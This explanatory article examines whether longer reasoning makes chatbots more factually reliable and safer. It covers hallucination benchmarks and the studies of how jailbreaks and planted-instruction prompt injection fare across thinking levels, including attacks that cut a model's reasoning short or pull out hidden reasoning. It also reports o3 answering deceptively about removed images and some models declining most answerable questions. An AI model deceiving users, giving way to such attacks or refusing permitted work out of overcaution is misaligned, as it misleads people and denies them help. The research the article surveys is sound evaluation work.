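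Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, show that this limit holds however a model uses the extra computing. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while working on the question, and R its final reply. The model's text depends on the correct answer only through what the model learned, and the reply depends on it only through that text, so

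I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the question has m equally likely answers, the chance of a wrong reply is at least

1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For someone's birthday, m is 365. If the model learned nothing about the date, I(A; M) is zero, and the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. (A blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. The formula gives only a lower bound.)

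The proof covers facts that can't be inferred from anything else in the training data. Many real facts are easier. For example, a model can narrow down a birth year from the year someone finished school. A web search removes the limit altogether because it brings in information from outside the model.

A model without a search tool may write as if it were checking something. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the size of a bail bond in 2006. With a limit of 256 thinking tokens, it planned a search it couldn't run, ran out of tokens and answered that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it wrote that it seemed to be getting confirmation, then gave a wrong amount.

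### Four kinds of reliability and how to measure them

A model can become more reliable in one way and less reliable in another, so it helps to consider factual errors, abstention, calibration and consistency separately.

The factual error rate is either the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain a false claim. If each of n claims is false with probability e, independently of the others, a response contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With 20 claims and a 2% error rate per claim, about a third of responses contain an error. On questions with short answers, the error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 20. It is wrong on 30% of all questions, 37.5% of those it answered, and 60% of those it didn't get right. Zhao and colleagues call the first measure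 the hallucination ratio, while Artificial Analysis calls the last the hallucination rate.

Abstention means declining to answer or admitting that the answer is unknown. Testers count how often a model abstains, sometimes using questions that have no answer. A model can have a low error rate simply because it abstains often. In the March 2026 results of *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, Claude 4.5 Haiku with reasoning was wrong on 22% of the questions, was right on 17% and gave no full answer to the rest. In August, the test's ranking listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, and a tiny model doesn't know most of the answers on the test.

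Ordinary accuracy scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so guessing can only raise a model's score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues, instead gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining. A model that is right with probability p gains 2p − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the model should answer only if p is above 90%, which is closer to what a patient would want.

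Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model says it is 90% sure of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To get one number for a whole test, a tester can sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The tests discussed below don't ask models for a percentage. They show something about calibration only through the questions a model chose to answer.

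Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. If its possible answers have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, two runs agree with probability q₁² + q₂² + …. For example, a model that gives one date 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will give the same date in two runs 68% of the time. Consistency doesn't imply accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

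### OpenAI's August 2026 tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for the models that reached ChatGPT that month, reports factual error rates on three sets of prompts: typical ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose all three to provoke mistakes, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use. A language model with web access checked each response for false claims, and OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were false and the share of responses that contained at least one false claim.

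Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets. In its announcement, OpenAI also reported that the share of responses to financial, medical and legal prompts with at least one error was 62% lower with Luna and 68% lower with Sol. If 20 in every 100 responses had contained an error, a 62% reduction would leave about eight.

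The automated grader also makes mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with a similar grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader had tended to identify more errors correctly than the humans had. A flawed grader can still rank two models correctly but may distort the size of the difference. For example, if it wrongly flags 2% of claims, a drop in the true error rate from 4% to 1% looks like a drop from about 6% to 3%, so a reduction of three-quarters appears to be only about half.

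Shorter answers contain fewer claims, which could also lower the share of responses with an error, but length alone is unlikely to explain a reduction of 62%. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, Luna's and Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, going from 20 claims to 16 would cut the share of responses with an error by only 17%.

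HealthBench scores responses against criteria written by physicians, which makes it a test of useful advice as well as correct facts. Long responses have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Responses of 2,000 characters keep their score. On the main benchmark, longer ones lose 2.99 points for every 500 extra characters, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate. Luna's raw score of 50.7 with an average of 1,567 characters becomes

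50.7 + 2.99 × (2,000 − 1,567) / 500 ≈ 53.3

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, adjusted (raw) | Luna, adjusted (raw) | Sol, adjusted (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 (50.9) | 53.3 (50.7) | 55.0 (52.1) |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 (21.3) | 28.7 (24.9) | 31.4 (27.1) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 (94.6) | 94.8 (94.6) | 95.5 (95.3) |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 (40.7) | 44.1 (46.8) | 54.0 (56.6) |

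OpenAI writes that Luna improved on all of these tests. On the main benchmark, this is true only after the adjustment for length, because Luna's raw score was slightly below GPT-5.5 Instant's. Luna's answers there were about as good and shorter, which makes them better only if brevity is worth as much as OpenAI assumes. On the Hard and Professional versions, Luna improved with or without the adjustment.

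None of these results measures the effect of pressing Think. OpenAI runs its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting in the product because most use happens there. It probably ran the factuality and health tests at that setting too, since the comparison is with an Instant model. The reductions therefore describe what free users gained from the new default model without pressing Think.

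A test at the highest effort setting, max, was less favorable. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the July version of Sol on AA-Omniscience and found that it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate. OpenAI tested a later version of Sol against a different model and on different kinds of questions, so the two results are compatible. Still, a large drop in errors on one test may not carry over to another, and the effort level could be one reason.

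### The same model at different effort levels

To measure the effect of extra thinking, a tester has to use the same model and change only the effort level. AA-Omniscience allows this comparison for several models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and software engineering. The questions are so hard that the share of wrong answers in the table is a poor guide to how often models are wrong in ordinary chat. The shares in the table are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis listed in March 2026.

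| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 28% | 62% | 10% | −34 |
| GPT-5, low | 37% | 47% | 15% | −10 |
| GPT-5, medium | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| GPT-5, high | 41% | 49% | 11% | −8 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29% | 43% | 28% | −14 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38% | 38% | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 44% | 45% | 11% | −1 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18% | 72% | 10% | −54 |
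| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22% | 33% | 45% | −11 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 24% | 41% | 35% | −17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, low | 47% | 45% | 8% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, high | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 45% | 42% | 13% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 46% | 33% | 21% | 14 |

Every OpenAI model in the table improved a lot between little or no reasoning and low or medium effort. At higher effort, GPT-5.2 got six more questions per hundred right but seven more wrong, because it declined fewer. About half of the answers it gave were right at both levels. GPT-5 mini had a lower net score at high effort than at medium. Opus 4.6 gave almost no more right answers at max effort, but nine fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

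Gemini 3 Pro improved on both measures, yet its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, rose from 85% to 91%. It got fewer questions wrong overall, but it declined to answer a smaller share of the questions it didn't get right. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate would think longer thinking had made its answers worse.

Newer models know much more, but their scores still differ little between the top effort levels. Claude Opus 5 scored 35 at extra high effort and 37 at max in August. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 with high effort and 43 with extra high. On a revised set of questions introduced in October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 64 at high effort, 65 at extra high and 67 at max. The model answered 77%, 78% and 79% of the questions correctly at those levels. Luna's gains on Artificial Analysis'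 general index don't show whether longer thinking makes factual answers more reliable for free users, because factual recall is only one of the index's ten tests.

To study why effort has these effects, Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models questions from three sets without web access and told most of the models to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their reasoning grew more than eightfold. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong. Two models made fewer errors when they thought longer, mostly because they declined more questions. For one of them, Grok-3 mini, 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared on SimpleQA became refusals and 7% became right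 answers.

The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how this happens. In one example, the model first guessed that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005". It then wrote about sources it couldn't open, such as the researcher's CV, and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, in which people favor evidence for what they already believe.

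They also report that wrong answers appear earlier in the chain at high effort, 17% of the way through on SimpleQA instead of 46%. This is weaker support than it seems, because the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long. Counted in tokens, the wrong answer appeared later at high effort, and the model wrote far more text after it.

Going from no thinking to some thinking helped more. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 went from 20% right and 25% wrong at minimal effort to 41% right and 15% wrong at low effort. Some models gained less clearly. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 10 more questions per hundred right, but 19 more wrong. The small Qwen3 8B got almost no answers right either way, but its wrong answers fell from 77% to 30% because it declined to answer more often. If ChatGPT's default chat does little or no reasoning, Think may give free users this first step from no thinking to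 some.

Longer thinking helped much more when the model could search. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for hard-to-find facts that meet several conditions at once. With a search tool, more thinking raised the share of right answers from 41% to 53% and cut the share of wrong ones from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

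### What has changed since o3 and AbstentionBench

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its newest reasoning models made up facts more often than an older one. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI attributed o3's result to it making more claims overall, both right and wrong. Because o1 was also a reasoning model, the comparison doesn't show that reasoning causes hallucination, though it is often cited as evidence of that.

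Later models gave fewer wrong answers, partly because they more often declined to answer. In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA without web access, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. Its successor, the small thinking version of GPT-5, answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined about half of the questions. The full-size thinking model improved less on this test, answering 40% incorrectly compared with 46% for o3. In typical ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, however, its claims were false 65% less often than o3's.

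AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in June 2025, tests whether models decline questions that lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. They found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average. One plausible cause is that the training problems all have answers, so training never rewards a model for declining to answer.

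OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. On AbstentionBench, the thinking version of GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3, so it still answered nearly half of them. The improvement was much larger when OpenAI asked the models about images it had removed. o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

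More recent results show that a reasoning model can be good at abstaining. When the AA-Omniscience test launched in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the current ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has a rate of 4%. The questions have changed since then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The test covers only questions that have an answer, so a model could do well on it and still fail to notice a false premise.

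### Asking the same question again

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal guessing. Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common answer. This barely improved accuracy for most of them, and the largest gain on SimpleQA was 4 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But all five gave fewer wrong answers with 15 runs than with one. The share of wrong answers fell by about 5 percentage points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for a small DeepSeek model.

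Wrong guesses tend to differ from run to run, so two abstentions in five runs can be enough to win the vote. When voting replaced one of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA, the replacement was an abstention 74% of the time and the right answer 26% of the time. For Qwen3 8B, it was an abstention 97% of the time.

A user can do something similar by asking a question again in a new chat. This is a good way to catch a made-up date, but it often misses a common misconception. Suppose a model gives the right answer 95% of the time on half of someone's questions. On the other half, its most common answer is wrong and comes up 30% of the time. Two runs then agree on about 90% of the first half but only about 9% of the second, so an answer that comes up twice is right about 91% of the time. If the model instead repeats a popular myth 90% of the time on the second half, two runs agree on the myth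 81% of the time, and an answer that comes up twice is right only 53% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of runs but not the effort level, so their results don't show whether a single long chain of thought gives more consistent answers than a short one. They also used short factual questions, whereas two long answers about a medical condition can agree on the main point but differ in a detail that matters.

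### Which everyday questions benefit

Longer thinking is most likely to help when the model has the facts and the hard part is combining them, as in comparing two phone contracts whose terms are in the message, or working out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The Pink Floyd question comes from FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts. GPT-5 got 15% of that set right at minimal effort and 65% at low effort. Medium effort added a few more points and high effort added none, so a modest amount of thinking is usually enough.

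A web search is better for facts that are recent, obscure or likely to change, such as a shop's opening hours, a new tax rule or who won a minor award. If one page answers the question, long thinking adds little. It becomes useful when the model has to compare sources or check several conditions. For example, to judge whether two medicines are safe together, the model should look up the interaction and then apply it to the person's doses and other medical conditions.

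Telling a model to answer only if it is sure can help when it can't search. Without that instruction, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong on more than 70% of SimpleQA questions. But the instruction made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline more than 80% of the questions, so it can make some models too cautious.

Neither thinking longer nor searching improves the answer much when any current model can answer the question at once, such as what the capital of France is. They also can't settle a question when the missing information is known only to the user or to nobody. A chatbot can't tell whether a rash is harmless without a photo or description, so it should ask for one. If a user asks whether a particular landlord will return a deposit, it can explain the rules but should say that it can't predict the outcome.

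## Whether longer thinking makes responses to harmful or distressed messages safer

Longer thinking makes a model harder to trick into breaking a clear rule, provided its developer has taught it the rule. It helps much less when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Training on conversations with people in distress has improved responses to them more than longer thinking has. In OpenAI's tests in late 2025, its fast models responded better to signs of psychosis or mania than its thinking models did.

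### How a model learns to reason about safety rules

Developers used to teach models safety mainly by example. People or another model labelled responses as acceptable or not according to a written policy, and training made acceptable ones more likely. Developers did not show the model the policy, so it had to infer the rules from the labels. It also had to start answering without reasoning first. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that these two limitations help explain why models complied with some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones.

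Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to apply them in its chain of thought. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It then collects prompts from different safety categories and places the relevant rules before each one. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the chain tends to refer to the rules because they are in the prompt. A second model, also given the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the weak ones.

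Next, OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the remaining chains and answers. The model can no longer copy the rules, so it has to learn them to write the same reasoning. In the final reinforcement learning stage, the model writes new answers and the second model scores them against the rules. Nobody has to write or label answers by hand, so it is easier to train on many rules. However, if the second model misreads a rule, the trained model can learn the same mistake.

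OpenAI published a chain of thought in which o1 works out that a user has disguised a request for help avoiding the police, checks it against the policy on illegal behavior and refuses. Reasoning can also prevent a needless refusal. If a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a model trained only on labels may react to the mention of dangerous chemicals, while a model that recalls the rule can notice that it allows safety advice. (The second case is a made-up example.)

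OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. o1 was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse, and it didn't refuse more harmless requests. The second result matters because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. But o1 differed from the other models in many ways besides its safety reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what longer thinking adds.

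### What extra thinking did for o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) isolated the effect of longer thinking by changing only how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. They didn't train the models against the attacks they studied.

In one test, forty people tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illegal behavior, extremism and self-harm. They worked at five thinking levels in random order, without knowing which level they were testing, and found 20 successful attacks at each. The researchers then tried every successful attack at the other four levels.

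| Thinking level | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

An attacker needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. If every attempt had the same chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once at the lowest level and a 60% chance at the highest. Longer thinking would stop many casual attempts, but most persistent attackers would still get through. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are probably due to chance.

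The results for attacks carried over from other levels may overstate the benefit of longer thinking. The attacks tried at level 1 had all worked at a higher level, while those tried at level 5 had all worked at a lower one. If models that think longer are harder to beat, the attacks tried at level 1 were stronger than those tried at level 5.

Automated tests mostly gave similar results. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks, the researchers used 60 requests and 35 jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the responses, which is roughly the result for an attacker who already knows the best jailbreaks for that request. The models' scores rose almost steadily with thinking time. In another test, the model answered questions from web pages containing planted instructions. With enough thinking, the success rate of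 these attacks fell to zero in most settings.

However, a program that could keep revising harmful requests in response to the model's answers succeeded within a few attempts at every thinking level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because much of the information has both legitimate and harmful uses, and even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. They compare the model to a judge and its rules to the law, since more time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly but doesn't settle what an unclear one should say.

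Longer thinking also offers no protection if an attacker can get the model to skip it. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes make o1-mini think less, which made it easier to trick. o1-preview resisted this much better. Providers can monitor for unusually short reasoning, so this kind of attack is easier to notice than most.

### When longer reasoning leaves a model no safer

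Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets usually helped the models ignore instructions planted in documents. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these instructions with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. The prompt had told the model to ignore them, so it had a clear rule to apply.

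Longer reasoning hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests in 45 categories, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% whatever its reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues also suggest ambiguity as the cause. Another possible explanation is that most of these models, unlike o1, weren't trained to recall written safety rules, so they had no specific rules to check requests against, however long they reasoned.

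The results were worse when Wu and colleagues ignored the final answer and looked for harmful material only in the reasoning. Scores on harmful requests then fell by 20% to 40% as the budgets grew. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, a chain of L tokens does so with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing exposure, the risk is 1% for a chain of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. Adding tokens can never lower this risk, because a longer chain still contains all the earlier tokens. The direction of the result was therefore almost certain in advance, and the experiment is mainly useful for measuring the size of the effect. A drop of 20% to 40% is serious for a product that shows users the full reasoning, because they can read what the final answer leaves out.

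OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide the full reasoning, which removes most but not all of this risk. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools may also act before it has finished thinking. In a test with simulated tools, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe actions every time with a budget of 100 tokens but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. Because the model didn't have real tools, this is weak evidence about commercial products.

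*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking adds more protection to models that already resist attacks well, and that differences in model size don't explain this. Its hypothesis is that thinking helps more the closer an attack is to something the model saw in training. Even light training on examples of attacks can therefore make later thinking more useful. This would explain why o1 gained more on harmful requests than the open models did, though the two groups also faced different tests.

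*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behavior that remains in reasoning models after deliberative alignment to the base model, the network the developer started from. On this view, a model can learn to reason about the rules and still keep some of the base model's behavior.

How a model uses its thinking time also matters. *Reasoning over Boundaries* tested models on 1,500 questions from five realistic settings with a total of 103 rules. Its procedure has the model first improve its answer, then look for safety risks, and finally check every relevant rule. In one setting, this raised the score by about 12 points without retraining. Very cautious models tended to be less helpful, and more helpful ones sometimes broke the rules, so a useful score has to measure both helpfulness and rule-following.

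OpenAI's results show that training can quickly close the safety gap between fast and thinking models, but the gap can soon reopen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant responded safely to 68% of prompts in a StrongREJECT test, compared with 97% for GPT-5 Thinking. In November, GPT-5.1 Instant reached 98% and GPT-5.1 Thinking 97%. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported 88% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 98% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on a harder selection of the prompts. OpenAI attributed some of Instant's failures to its automated grader and the rest to a real decline on requests about illegal behavior.

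### Sending people in distress to a reasoning model

The evidence from jailbreaks may not carry over to users who are suicidal or losing touch with reality, because they usually aren't trying to trick the model and the rules for such cases leave a lot to judgment. With these users, the model can do harm by missing the signs, agreeing with a delusion or encouraging them to rely on it instead of other people.

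On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI justified the plan with tests in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted attacks better. Those results concern rule-following in general, and the announcement included no figures for conversations with people in distress.

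By late September, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT chose a model for each message and switched only temporarily. It could send the message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive topics, and it would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, so at least some users had noticed the change of model.

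A router for distress has to find very rare messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If these shares still hold, they amount to 1.5 million and 700,000 people among a billion weekly users. About 0.05% of messages, or 500 per million, contained signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would flag about 10,400 per million, of which 450, or 4%, would be real cases. Wrongly flagged users would wait longer for an answer and might find its tone strange, but a detector that flagged fewer of them would probably miss more people in danger.

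### Retraining the default model

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-5 Instant, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, who wrote ideal responses and rated and analysed the model's answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model before and after the update on difficult conversations, scored by an automated grader. The share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 27% to 93% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% in conversations about unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In two self-harm tests, it rose from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%.

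OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the results exaggerate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. They also exaggerate the improvement if the new model got better mainly at the kinds of cases OpenAI had already identified. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. Their ratings are a useful check on the automated grader, but the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Differences of a few points in the automated scores may therefore reflect one grader's standards as much as real differences in safety.

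The GPT-5.1 system card, published in November, compares fast and thinking models by the share of their responses that didn't break OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm, intent | Self-harm, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 25.1% | 68.8% | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 94.4% | 98.6% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
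| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

These results support OpenAI's September decision, since GPT-5 Thinking did better than the August version of Instant in every column. But after the October update, sending someone with signs of psychosis from Instant to GPT-5 Thinking would have raised the failure rate in this test from under 6% to over 53%. OpenAI may have avoided this, because its October post describes sending users to "safer models" without specifying reasoning models.

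GPT-5.1 Thinking still failed nearly three times as often as GPT-5.1 Instant on mental health and about four times as often on emotional reliance. It did better on self-harm intent and no better on self-harm instructions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time, because OpenAI trained the two models differently and Instant sometimes thinks before it answers too. It does show that a thinking model isn't necessarily safer for someone in distress, and that training for these conversations can improve safety more than switching to a model that thinks longer.

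The scores aren't stable enough for exact comparisons between system cards. The October card gives the August version of GPT-5 Instant 51% on emotional reliance, while the November card gives the same version 69%. OpenAI had warned that these new tests might change.

### What free users lost with the router

OpenAI ended automatic switching for Free and Go users on December 11, 2025. Gizmodo reported that the company also stopped sending those users' sensitive messages to its reasoning model, partly because GPT-5.2 Instant could now handle them better. But the release note Gizmodo quoted covers only questions on which reasoning might help, with no reference to distress, so OpenAI may have kept a separate safety route.

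The GPT-5.2 system card, published the same day, shows how removing every such route would have affected free users. Instant complied with the policy in 99.5% of the mental health conversations, and Thinking in 91.5%. Thinking scored higher on emotional reliance (95.5% against 93.8%) and self-harm (96.3% against 93.8%). Removing the route would therefore have helped people with signs of psychosis or mania in this test, but Instant failed on self-harm about two thirds more often than Thinking. People in crisis could still select Thinking from the menu, but few are likely to consider which model they are using.

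### Simulated conversations in August 2026

OpenAI also used whole conversations to test the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026. A program plays a difficult user and reacts to each reply, so the conversation can go in directions that fixed prompts wouldn't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the share of the model's messages that didn't violate the safety policy.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
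|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Sol's share of unsafe messages on self-harm tripled from 3.3% in the June version to 9.9%, though it remained below May's 14.8%. OpenAI calls the increase statistically significant and considers Sol largely comparable to the June version on the other two topics. The share for Luna, the model that free users received, rose almost as much, to 8.9%, but OpenAI's discussion of the increase mentions only Sol.

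A small increase in the rate of unsafe replies can add up over a long conversation. If unsafe replies occurred independently, a simulated conversation with 20 replies would have a 49% chance of containing at least one at the June model's rate and an 88% chance at Sol's. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so the true figures are likely lower. OpenAI's test with fixed conversations found almost no change on self-harm, with scores of 93.7% for the June model, 93.4% for Sol and 93.2% for Luna. The problem therefore seems to appear mainly when a conversation develops over several turns.

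OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesired responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in online tests, in which real users talked to the new models. It planned to keep monitoring after the release and to investigate why these results differed from those with simulated users. Real users are less adversarial than simulated ones, which may fully explain the difference. But an online test can also miss a real increase because the relevant messages are rare.

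Suppose each model answers a million messages, of which 500 show signs of suicidal thoughts. If the old model answers 1% of those badly, it gives about five bad answers. A new model that fails twice as often gives about ten, but chance alone would fairly often produce a gap of five even if the models were equally good. OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations its August test covered. When it released GPT-5.1, it warned that such early measurements had wide margins of error. The two methods disagreed then too, with GPT-5.1 Thinking looking slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in the offline test and clearly better online.

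Results on other disallowed content were mixed. Sol scored lower than the June model on gore (77% compared with 83%) and sexual content (91% compared with 97%). Luna scored higher on gore and about the same on sexual content. In tests of the stricter rules for users under 18, both new models handled eating disorders much better (81% compared with 64%). OpenAI found both models comparable to recent models on jailbreaks but called that test a work in progress.

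All these safety results come from the lowest thinking setting, so they don't show whether pressing Think would have prevented the unsafe replies on self-harm. The older comparisons give some reason to expect a small benefit on self-harm, because GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking both did better than the Instant models released with them. They give no reason to expect a benefit on mental health, where GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse than the Instant models.

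### Safeguards outside the model

OpenAI tests the model without ChatGPT's other protections. In the product, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check for harmful content, and a separate filter is meant to block graphic sexual material. ChatGPT also shows crisis hotlines and reminds people to take breaks. If it detects that a teenager is in acute distress, it can notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's.

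These safeguards make the thinking level less important because they can catch some of the model's mistakes however long it thinks. If they caught 80% of the unsafe messages in the simulated self-harm conversations, 2% of Sol's messages would still be unsafe, compared with 0.7% for the June model. The difference would shrink from 6.6 percentage points to 1.3, though Sol would still be about three times as likely to send an unsafe message. The safeguards protect less if they miss the same cases as the model, such as when a user never mentions suicide directly.

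In May 2026, OpenAI described a safeguard for such indirect cases. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and can use them in later conversations, but only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% when the danger was to other people. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 39% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 56%, leaving 44% of responses unsafe, or from 70% to 97%, leaving 3% unsafe.

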